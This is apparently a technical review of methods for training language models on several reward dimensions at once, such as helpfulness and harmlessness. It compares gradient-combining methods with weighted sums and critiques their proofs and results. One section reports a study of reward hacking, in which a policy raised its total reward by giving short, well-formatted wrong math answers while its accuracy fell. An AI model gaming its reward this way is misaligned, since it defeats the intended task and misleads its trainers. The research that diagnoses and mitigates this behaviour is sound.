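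Each gradient is divided by its loss because Lᵢ/‖∇Lᵢ‖ estimates how far the policy would have to move, at the current slope, to bring the loss to zero. The longer this distance, the shorter the vector ∇Lᵢ/Lᵢ, and MGDA gives shorter vectors more weight. The estimate assumes that every loss can get close to zero, which is not true when dimensions conflict. If two dimensions rank a pair of responses in opposite order, their losses on that pair add up to at least 1.39.

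Vári-Kakas and colleagues' abstract describes the result as a shared descent direction, but choosing the weights from one set of vectors and applying them to another breaks MGDA's guarantee. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−9, 3) and the losses are 1 and 10. Dividing by the losses gives (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.3), and the weights are about 0.49 and 0.51. The combination of the original gradients is then

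0.49 × (1, 0) + 0.51 × (−9, 3) ≈ (−4.1, 1.5).

A step in the opposite direction, (4.1, −1.5), raises the first loss at a rate of about 4.1. If the method had applied the weights to the divided gradients, both losses would have fallen.

Losses in DPO seldom differ by a factor of ten, so the failure above is unlikely. At the start of training the policy is identical to its reference model, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every dimension. Dividing all the gradients by the same number doesn't affect the weights, so MGDA-Decoupled's first step is the same as plain MGDA's. The two methods stay similar as long as the losses stay close together, so MGDA-Decoupled may share plain MGDA's bias towards small gradients. The language-model experiments don't include plain MGDA, so we can't tell from them what dividing by the loss contributed.

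### Small gains on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on pairs from 49,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on another 15,000. The table gives the overall net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) against the best-rated responses. "Summed ratings" is ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by the total of the four ratings, and "equal weights" minimizes the average of the four separate DPO losses.

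| Training | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| Summed ratings | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled ranks first for both models, but it leads equal weights by only 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. The researchers tested for statistical significance only between each method and the starting model. On Gemma, GroupDRO's 1.5-point lead over the starting model wasn't significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's 1.2-point lead over equal weights probably isn't either.

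MGDA-Decoupled also had a higher net win rate than equal weights on each of the four dimensions for both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues conclude from this that it got closer to the Pareto front. As evidence, these eight wins are closer to two independent wins than to eight, because GPT-4o judged the same responses on all four dimensions, and a response that is better on one tends to be better on the others.

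Comparing the rows for summed ratings and equal weights shows the effect of splitting more directly. Keeping the four dimensions separate and simply averaging their gradients improved results by 2.2 points for Qwen but only 0.2 for Gemma. Some of the gain may come from more data, since the separate losses draw a batch of pairs for every dimension at each step.

The methods may have had little room to differ. UltraFeedback's dimensions overlap heavily, and the penalty coefficient β was high, at 0.5, which pulls every objective towards the same reference model. The paper gives the learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁷ in one place and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in another. Either is low enough that one pass through the data may not have changed the models much. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains for objectives that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

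### RACO: limiting CAGrad's correction

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a multi-gradient method, RACO, on objectives of this kind. RACO also uses a separate DPO loss for each dimension, but it builds on CAGrad instead of MGDA. Each preference pair has a label for every dimension, so the objectives can share the forward pass.

The user sets weights w, and RACO computes the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ, where gᵢ is now the gradient of the i-th loss. CAGrad corrects g₀ in the direction of a second weighted average of the gradients, whose weights p favour the objective that would otherwise improve least. Before applying this correction, RACO lowers any pᵢ above wᵢ to wᵢ. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's are 0.3 and 0.7, RACO uses 0.3 and 0.2. The second objective's share of the correction falls from 70 to 40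 per cent, which is still twice the weight the user gave it.

Chen and colleagues argue that without this limit, CAGrad can give too much weight to an objective that the user considers unimportant. When they trained with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad did put most of the correction on the objective weighted 0.2, and adding the limit improved the results on both objectives. The limit made less difference when the user's weights were nearly equal.

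They prove that with small enough steps and c below 1, the gradient of the weighted loss goes to zero. Any point where it is zero is Pareto stationary. The theorem shows that the correction doesn't stop training from reaching a stationary point of the user's chosen objective. It doesn't show that RACO finds a better compromise, because ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same guarantee. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while training uses random batches, as the paper acknowledges. Lu and Jiang similarly caution that convergence guarantees for classical scalarisation often assume convexity or determinism and don't carry over cleanly to language models.

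A second theorem shows that, for two objectives, the limit increases the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss at each step compared with CAGrad. The proof measures how closely the correction aligns with g₀. The alignment would be perfect if the correction pointed along g₀, and RACO would then be ordinary training with a longer step. The theorem therefore supports RACO over CAGrad, but by the same measure, weighted-sum training with a longer step would do at least as well as either.

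Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a tiny policy that chooses between two responses to each of two prompts. The two objectives conflict on both prompts, and the user gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Training | First loss | Second loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
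| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

CAGrad's first step lowers both losses, but RACO's raises the first loss, and by more than the weighted sum's does. RACO's correction is almost parallel to g₀ here (the cosine is 0.98), so it lowers the weighted loss further mostly because it takes a longer step. After 100 steps the weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss, as expected, since that is all it minimises. RACO ends up between the other two. It protects the first objective more than the weighted sum does, but its weighted loss, which is what the user asked to minimise, is slightly higher.

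### RACO's results on summaries and safety

The first experiment used about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair had one label for quality, chosen by annotators, and one for conciseness, which went to the shorter summary. The two labels conflicted in 60 per cent of the pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five settings of the weights. They compared RACO with AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training, and with DPO applied to a weighted sum of the losses. With unequal weights, the alternatives generally improved the objective with the larger weight and made the other worse, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front for both models.

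For each objective, the measure is the average of σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)) over 2,000 held-out pairs. If the two labels disagree on a pair, y⁺ and y⁻ swap between objectives, so the two values add up to one and no method can improve both. RACO's joint gains must therefore come from the pairs in which the shorter summary was also the better one. Learning these preferences better is useful, but it doesn't show that RACO resolved the conflict between quality and length.

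A second experiment is more informative because it scores summaries that the policies wrote themselves. Two judge models rated summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and for faithfulness to the original. RACO again had the best front, and its lead was largest when the weights were most unequal.

Chen and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on BeaverTails for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO's front was again better overall, though at high harmlessness weights it gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, then compared RACO's responses with those of the two alternatives. Across three weight settings, RACO's 24 win rates ranged from 43 to 79 per cent, and six were below 50.

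The win rates seem to come from a test of only 83 prompts. They match fractions of 83 to within rounding, if a tie counts as half a win, and the Safe RLHF set of harmful prompts is also that size. In a test this small, chance alone could easily produce a win rate anywhere from 39 to 61 per cent, and only about a third of the win rates are above that range. RACO also had an extra setting, c, which the researchers chose separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the weighted sum has no equivalent setting to tune.

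RACO still has the strongest evidence of the three methods, because its results cover several models and conflicting objectives, and include a comparison with a weighted sum that uses the same weights. *CoCoA* (2026) uses a variant of PCGrad to combine two training objectives, adapting to a culture when the context calls for it and staying neutral otherwise. Replacing that variant with a plain weighted sum of the same gradients left both scores essentially unchanged. However, these objectives apply in different contexts, so they may conflict less than two scores of the same response.

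### Needs, guarantees and priorities

The three methods need different data, and none of them fully keeps MGDA's promise to improve every objective.

| | GAPO | MGDA-Decoupled | RACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A sub-reward model for each dimension | Preference pairs for each dimension | Preference pairs labelled on every dimension |
| Gradients used to choose weights | Last layer | Whole model | One full gradient per objective |
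| When a small step improves every objective | If the last layer is representative | If the losses are about equal | No general guarantee |
| User's priorities | None, or fixed weights in P-GAPO | None | Weights on the losses |

Only GAPO uses sub-reward models during training. It can therefore learn from the policy's own responses, but those responses change as training goes on, and a harmlessness model that is unreliable on ordinary questions will give a misleading gradient. The two DPO methods use a fixed set of pairs, so developers can label every response in advance. A developer who has sub-reward models but no such labels could use the models to label the pairs once, but the labels would include the models' errors.

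The DPO methods also need less hardware than reinforcement learning. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used a single Nvidia B200 GPU for models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used eight H200s for models of up to 8 billion.

MGDA-Decoupled is the least suitable for a developer with definite priorities, because it has no way to specify them. RACO's weights have the clearest meaning, since they define the loss that training eventually minimises. But this makes RACO similar to a weighted sum by design, and the more strictly it follows the weights, the less it can protect an objective with a low weight.

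Another way to express priorities is to rank the objectives. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that picks out and explains technical terms in online product descriptions. Its method, MMPO, starts with the gradient of the most important objective and removes from each later gradient any component along the earlier ones, which gives a set of perpendicular directions, u₁, u₂ and so on. It then projects the weighted sum of the original gradients onto each direction and adds the projections.

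As written, this step does not change the update, because the weighted sum lies within the space that the directions span, and adding its pieces back together returns the same vector whatever the order of priority. With gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1), for example, the sum is (3, 2) before and after. The update changes only in a later stage, which limits each piece to a range derived from gradients computed on prompts with extra instructions to be complete, accurate or thorough.

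Mao and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with MMPO reached 94.1 per cent completeness and 73.4 per cent accuracy on nearly 9,000 products, 10.5 and 2.9 points higher than with GRPO. MMPO also corrects biases in the user feedback and smooths sparse rewards, so the gain can't be attributed to the gradient rule alone.

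## Combining the rewards before taking the gradient

A multi-gradient method needs a backward pass for every objective. Researchers who train on several rewards usually save compute by scoring each response on every dimension, combining the scores into one number, and running a single backward pass. These methods differ in when and how they combine the scores. None of them compares the objectives' gradients, so they can't check whether a step will make one of the objectives worse.

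### The reward with the largest spread dominates

The simplest method is to sum the rewards with fixed weights. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a small reward model to score responses for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, then used the equally weighted sum of the four scores as the reward in GRPO. On prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the smallest policy's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70, and its other three scores rose by 0.04 to 0.13. These scores came from the same reward model used to train the policy, so some of the gain may come from the policy exploiting that model's errors.

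This method doesn't need a split reward, because a single reward model with the same totals would give the same gradient. The separate scores only help the developer see what is happening and change the weights.

Equal weights don't give the rewards equal influence, though. Write Aₖ for the GRPO advantage that reward k would give on its own, σₖ for that reward's standard deviation within the group, and σ for the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The advantage from the weighted sum is then

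A = (w₁σ₁A₁ + … + wₘσₘAₘ) / σ,

a relationship that Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) use in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*. Each reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread.

Suppose a policy is learning to call software tools with two rewards. One ranges from −3 to 3 depending on how correct the call is, and the other is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise.

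| Response | Correctness | Format | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The standard deviations are 2.24 for correctness and 0.5 for format. The sum of the two rewards ranks the responses exactly as correctness alone does. Even if the developer puts 80 per cent of the weight on format, correctness has slightly more influence, because its weighted standard deviation is 0.45 (0.2 × 2.24) and format's is 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5).

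Rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1, as Li, Li and colleagues did, gives them the same range but not the same spread, and the spread changes during training. If a share p of responses passes a pass-or-fail test, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half of them pass and 0.1 when 99 per cent do. The test then has a fifth of its earlier influence, even though its weight is the same. This is reasonable for a test the policy nearly always passes, but a test that 99 per cent of responses fail has equally little influence, even though the policy has the most to learn from it.

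### GDPO: normalising each reward first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out another problem with using GRPO on a sum. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses to each prompt. The responses have totals of 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 2 on another. GRPO gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, because doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation (calculated here by dividing by one less than the number of responses). Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that a response that earns both rewards should get a stronger training signal than one that earns only one.

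Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) computes a separate advantage Aₖ within the group for each reward. It then rescales the weighted sum w₁A₁ + … + wₘAₘ across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the steps larger. Before this rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. σₖ no longer appears in the formula, so a reward's range doesn't affect its influence.

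GDPO recovers less signal than the paper claims. In one of its examples, one reward gives three responses 1, 1 and 0 and the other gives them 0, 0 and 1, so each response has a total of 1. GRPO learns nothing from this group, and Liu, Dong and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. But the advantages for the two rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for each response. With two equally weighted rewards, the advantages always cancel when the totals are equal, because one reward is then a constant minus the other. The list of animals and the refusal in the hunting example, which had equal totals, therefore still give no signal.

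Separate normalisation can also amplify noise. Suppose eight answers to the roast chicken question are all harmless, but a learned harmlessness model gives them scores that differ by about 0.01 for no good reason. GDPO scales up these differences to the same spread as the helpfulness scores. A pass-or-fail test doesn't have this problem, because all eight answers would get the same score and therefore an advantage of zero. A developer with learned sub-reward models could set a minimum for the standard deviation, so that tiny differences stay small.

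### Results with GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. For tool calling, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times with each method, using the reward ranges in the table above. GDPO scored higher on both correctness and format. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format. This fits the scale explanation, since removing that division leaves the difference in range unchanged.

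The mathematics experiments used one reward for correct answers and another for limiting length. The correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3 per cent higher than GRPO's for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and up to 2.3 per cent higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. More responses also stayed short with GDPO.

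When one reward was much easier to obtain than another, weights were a poor way to set priorities, because the policy tended to maximise the easy reward whatever its weight. Giving the easy reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better. For example, a short answer gets its bonus only if it is correct. With this condition, the total is no longer a weighted sum.

Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used it to train a model that searches for information, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own method. The table shows some of the second paper's results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with tool-calling figures as percentages and the others as reward scores.

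| Test | Measure | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Correct format | 64.4 | 93.8 |
| Tool calling | Accuracy | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| General instructions | Usefulness | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| General instructions | Harmlessness | 3.49 | 3.44 |

GDPO greatly improved the format of tool calls. On prompts from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, it was slightly worse than the plain sum on usefulness and harmlessness, but the difference was within 0.01. Usefulness and harmlessness were scored by learned reward models, so this test is the closest to a split reward model. Normalising each reward made almost no difference in this test, perhaps because the two rewards already had similar spreads.

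GDPO needs a split reward because it uses each reward's spread. It accounts for the size of the scores but not the directions of the gradients, so a step can still make one objective worse.

### A theorem about separate normalisation

Adams and colleagues try to calculate how much a policy loses on the weighted sum if training normalises the rewards separately. They study models that process images as well as text and learn to use tools. For m rewards and groups of G responses, their theorem says that the loss is at most

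(m(m − 1) / 2G) · Σ wⱼwₖ |Cov(rⱼ, rₖ)| + ((m − 1) / G) · s².

The sum covers every pair of rewards, and Cov is their covariance. s² is the largest variance of the difference between an advantage from one reward and the advantage from the total. The theorem assumes that the objective's gradient changes smoothly, gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance, nested tool calls are limited, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the theorem were right, separate normalisation would do very little harm with large groups.

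A simple example contradicts it. Suppose half of a group's responses score 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, the other half score 0 and 0.1, and the rewards' weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sums are 0.4 for the first half and 0.06 for the second, so ordinary GRPO favours the first half. Normalising each reward separately turns its scores into advantages of 1 and −1. The weighted advantages are then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for the first half and 0.2 for the second, so training favours the second half. A larger group doesn't change this disagreement, but it shrinks the bound towards zero.

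The error is in the proof, which bounds the difference between the total advantage and the sum of (wₖσₖ/σ)Aₖ. That difference is always zero by the formula at the start of this section, so it can't measure the effect of replacing the coefficients wₖσₖ/σ with wₖ.

Adams and colleagues also report experiments in which the loss shrinks as the rewards become more aligned. They define alignment as the sum of the weighted covariances over all pairs of rewards, divided by the variance of the total. Since that variance contains each covariance twice, alignment can't exceed 0.5, but the reported values go up to 0.9. The formula for A is correct and useful, but neither the theorem nor these experiments give a reason to expect the two kinds of normalisation to agree.

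### PAMA: the minimum-norm problem on advantages

PAMA applies MGDA's idea to advantages instead of gradients. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, begin by changing PPO so that every negative advantage becomes zero. They then show that the length of a weighted average of the objectives' gradients is at most the size of the same weighted average of the advantages, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. Leaving out that factor, as MGDA-UB does with a similar bound, gives the problem

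minimise (c₁A₁ + … + cₘAₘ)², where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

Each Aᵢ is now a single number, so the answer can be calculated without a search. If the advantages have different signs, some weighted average is zero. If they are all positive, the smallest possible average is the smallest advantage, and all the weight goes to that objective. Because PAMA has already replaced negative advantages with zero, the result is always the smallest advantage after that replacement. A response with advantages of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness gets 0.3, and one with 0.8 and −0.5 gets 0. PAMA therefore never directly lowers the probability of a very harmful response, which falls only when other responses become more likely.

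He and Maghsudi calculate that for ten objectives and ten billion parameters, choosing MGDA's weights takes about 10¹² operations and choosing PAMA's takes ten. This saving is small compared with the computation used in training, since a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and a policy of that size therefore uses 10¹² operations to process about 50 tokens. PAMA saves far more by running one backward pass instead of ten and by not storing ten gradients. He and Maghsudi could train a seven-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 GPU.

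They also claim that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point if the gradients change smoothly, the steps are small enough and the rewards are bounded. But their proof treats the policy as a single number, while a real policy chooses among many responses. Suppose it is equally likely to give any of three responses, whose advantages on two objectives are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). If the rule applies to each response separately, all three get 0 and training stops. But the policy isn't Pareto stationary, since moving probability away from the third response would improve both objectives. If the rule applies to averages over a batch instead, all the weight goes to one objective at a time, and a step along that objective's gradient may make the other worse.

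PAMA trained GPT-2 to write positive and long film reviews, GPT-2 XL to write funny and long responses, and Llama 2 7B to write harmless and long ones. It beat a fixed weighted sum and MGDA-UB on both rewards in the first two experiments, and its gains were steadier in the third. With GPT-2 XL, the weighted sum improved length but barely improved humour, which could be another case of one reward's spread dominating. The experiments are a weak test of conflicting objectives because all three use length as one of the two rewards, and a policy can usually write more without becoming less funny or less harmless. PAMA failed in a later independent test.

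PAMA and MGDA both need a split reward. But PAMA discards the information about which responses and parameters each objective depends on, so it does not guarantee, as MGDA does, that a small step improves every objective.

### Harmlessness as a limit

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues set a limit on the average cost and let training find the weight for harmlessness, instead of having the developer choose it. The policy's reward for each response is r(x, y) − λ · C(x, y), where r is the helpfulness score, C is the cost and λ is a nonnegative multiplier. Training alternates between updating the policy on this combined reward and updating λ, which rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

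To see why this helps, suppose a single parameter θ measures how fully a policy answers risky questions. Its average helpfulness is 2θ, its average cost is θ² − 1, and the cost limit is 0. For a fixed λ, the combined objective 2θ − λ(θ² − 1) is highest at θ = 1/λ.

| λ | θ | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 |

With λ = 0.5 the policy is too harmful, and with λ = 2 it is more cautious than the limit requires. An adaptive λ can start at either value and should move towards 1. Its use also means that the units of helpfulness no longer matter, though the zero point of the cost still does. If someone doubles every helpfulness score, λ settles at 2 and the policy still ends up at θ = 1.

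The multiplier λ changes only after the cost has changed, so the policy and λ can overshoot in turn. Liang and colleagues describe constrained training in general as often unstable and hard to optimise. A limit on the average cost can also hide bad responses, as averaging did in the wasps' nest example.

Safe RLHF needs a split reward because a limit on harm requires a separate measure of harm. While the cost is below the limit, λ falls towards zero and training can trade harmlessness for helpfulness, whereas MGDA searches for a step that improves both. Safe RLHF therefore suits a developer who wants responses to be as helpful as possible once they are safe enough, but it is less suitable for someone who thinks any reduction in harm is worth having.

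### When the total rises and accuracy falls

A fixed weighted sum can encourage bad behaviour even if every reward measures what it should. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a limited length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97, while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The policy had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3, whereas a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted scores 1.

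A short, well-formatted correct answer would score 3, so the policy hadn't maximized its reward. Yuan and colleagues argue that it was trapped because format and length are easy to learn. Nearly all the sampled responses soon satisfied both, and too few were correct for GRPO to learn much from them.

Adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP) addresses this by changing the weights during training. It gives a reward more weight if its average is low compared with the others, if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. It multiplies these three factors and rescales the weights to average 1. Suppose the average reward is 0.3 for correctness and 0.95 for both format and length. With the paper's default settings, comparing the averages alone would give weights of about 2.39 for correctness and 0.31 for each of the others. A correct answer that fails the other two tests would then score about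 2.39, compared with 0.61 for a wrong answer that passes both.

The table shows percentages averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
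| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Equal weights with GRPO produced the worst accuracy but the highest equally weighted average, which is what that policy was trained on. So part of the problem is that the weights didn't match what the researchers wanted. They also tried a fixed sum with twice as much weight on accuracy as on each of the other rewards, which raised accuracy only to 45.9. But with those weights, a correct answer that fails the other tests gets the same total reward as a wrong one that passes them. If the format and length rewards were given only for correct answers, as Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest for easy rewards, wrong answers would get no reward.

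The loss of accuracy also depended on the algorithm. The same three rewards, equally weighted, lowered accuracy by 18 points under GRPO, about 3 under GDPO and less than 2 under PPO, although PPO also learned much less about format. Adding the rewards together therefore can't fully explain the loss.

AMRP made little difference with a split reward model. Yuan and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 prompts and used ArmoRM's outputs for helpfulness, correctness and coherence both as rewards and to score the results. AMRP raised the average score from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They attribute the small gains to the three scores being highly correlated and mostly improving together, which leaves little imbalance to correct.

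AMRP needs separate scores to set its weights, but it can't distinguish a neglected objective from one that can't improve. If the policy's humour score stays low because most questions don't call for jokes, AMRP will keep raising the weight on humour. A multi-gradient method could at least detect that humour's gradient was close to zero, or that following it would harm the other objectives.

### Training a policy for each reward

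Liang and colleagues propose PRISM, which combines policies instead of rewards. It trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward. To generate each token, PRISM adds the positive policies' logits (the scores a network gives to possible next tokens) with weights α₁ to αₘ and subtracts the negative policy's logits with weight γ. The weights satisfy α₁ + … + αₘ − γ = 1.

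In theory this is closer to a weighted sum of rewards than the paper's title suggests. The best policy for reward k alone is proportional to π₀ · exp(rₖ/β). If there is no negative policy, raising each of these policies to the power αₖ and multiplying them gives

π₀ · exp((α₁r₁ + … + αₘrₘ)/β),

which is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum. The negative policy adds a penalty for failing on any one reward. PRISM is also only an approximation to this formula, because it combines the policies token by token and the formula applies to whole responses.

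A user can change the weights after training, whereas a policy trained on a weighted sum of rewards must be retrained to use new weights. When Liang and colleagues raised the weight on one of three tool-calling rewards from 0.25 to 0.55, the corresponding measure improved each time.

PRISM also turns one task with several scores into something like several tasks. Its policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix that sets which reward the network pursues. The network can therefore write a full list of animals with the helpfulness prefix and a refusal with the harmlessness prefix. The policies' gradients can still conflict in the shared parameters, but no single policy has to satisfy both rewards during its own update. The two answers conflict again when PRISM adds the policies' logits.

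On the general instructions in the earlier table, PRISM scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for GRPO on the summed reward. It also scored 0.02 to 0.12 points higher on both measures on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. These gains in reward-model scores are small, but GDPO showed none.

The gains on science questions were larger for the smallest models. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7 overall and GDPO scored 45.0, and most of the difference came from following the required format. The reported lead of 8 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct seems to be a mistake. The paper averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both, but one of PRISM's averages doesn't match its three components. Correcting it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

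It isn't clear how much the separate policies contribute. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with one shared positive policy in the tool-calling test, the rate of correct formatting fell from 95.2 to 94.0 per cent and accuracy fell from 53.5 to 52.6 per cent. Both figures were still slightly above GDPO's.

PRISM needs a separate reward for every positive policy, and it saves less computation than the other methods in this section. With m rewards, each token requires computation from m + 1 policies, both in training and whenever someone uses the model. A multi-gradient method needs extra computation only during training and then produces an ordinary policy.

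## Whether multi-gradient training beats a weighted sum

Extra backward passes are worthwhile only if they produce a better policy than a single pass on a weighted sum would. The comparison also has to use well-chosen weights, because a sum with poor weights is easy to beat.

### What a weighted sum can reach

The theoretical argument for multi-gradient methods is that some Pareto optimal solutions don't maximise any weighted sum. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove this for small linear networks that learn several regression tasks. The tasks share one hidden layer, and each has its own output weights. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model, so the Pareto front is a single point and any weighted sum leads to it. With fewer units, the tasks compete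 and the achievable results form several surfaces. A balanced solution can then lie in a valley where the surfaces meet, which no weighted sum reaches.

Suppose three tasks share one hidden unit, and the ideal predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.2. One Pareto optimal setting of the network captures 36 per cent of the variation in each task's ideal predictions. Three other settings each capture 80 per cent for a different task and 20 per cent for each of the other two. Across these three settings, the average for every task is 40 per cent, so whatever the weights, at least one of them has a better weighted sum than the balanced setting.

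With the same numbers, however, someone who picked one of the lopsided settings at random each time would average 40 per cent on every task, which is better than the balanced setting. Hu and colleagues themselves propose randomisation as a remedy.

A language model already chooses its responses at random. Its expected reward on dimension i is the average over prompts of

Σ π(y | x) · rᵢ(x, y), summed over all responses y,

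which is linear in the policy's probabilities. In the wasps' nest example, the cautious answer scored (3, 5) and the reckless one (5, 2), so giving each half the time averaged (4, 3.5). The set of attainable expected rewards is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that with stochastic policies this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and that every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term convex hull for the policies that maximise some weighted sum, so in this case the hull includes the whole Pareto front.

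Many policies can maximise the same weighted sum. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the cautious and reckless answers both total 3.8, and so does every mixture of them. At 0.59 the best policy always gives the cautious answer, and at 0.61 it always gives the reckless one. A developer who wanted a mixture couldn't reliably get one by adjusting the weights.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model removes this jump. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the cautious answer 73 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.58 and half the time at 0.6. The convexity argument still holds with the penalty, and also applies to DPO losses, provided that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses.

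The argument is weaker for a real language model because that proviso may not hold. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) studies convexity and Pareto optimality in this setting. Lu and Jiang point out that the resulting guarantees for weighted sums need strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. A real policy is one network with limited capacity, so it may be able to represent two policies separately but not their mixture. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their probabilities either. A developer could keep both networks and choose between them at random, but that takes twice the storage.

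Developers also often run a finished model at a low temperature, which makes it pick the most likely token nearly every time. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that stochastic policies can achieve outcomes that deterministic ones can't, so removing the randomness may bring back the gaps in the front. The theorem is also about the best policy for a given set of weights, and gradient training may never find that policy.

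These are reasons to doubt that a weighted sum can reach every good compromise, but they don't show that MGDA does better. Although MGDA can stop at a point that no weighted sum would reach, where it stops depends on where it started, and the developer can't direct it toward a particular compromise.

A larger network can represent more mixtures, so the Pareto front between two scores of the same response should get closer to convex, although the network can't remove the trade-off as it can between separate tasks. The theoretical objection to weighted sums therefore probably gets weaker for a split reward model as the policy grows.

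### The dispute in supervised learning

Researchers debated this question for supervised multi-task learning before they debated it for language models. Hu and colleagues cite three 2022 studies, led by Kurin, Xin and Lin, which reported that a weighted sum matches or beats the specialised methods when the hyperparameters and regularisation are well chosen. If so, gains over an untuned weighted sum are weak evidence that the gradient rule itself helps.

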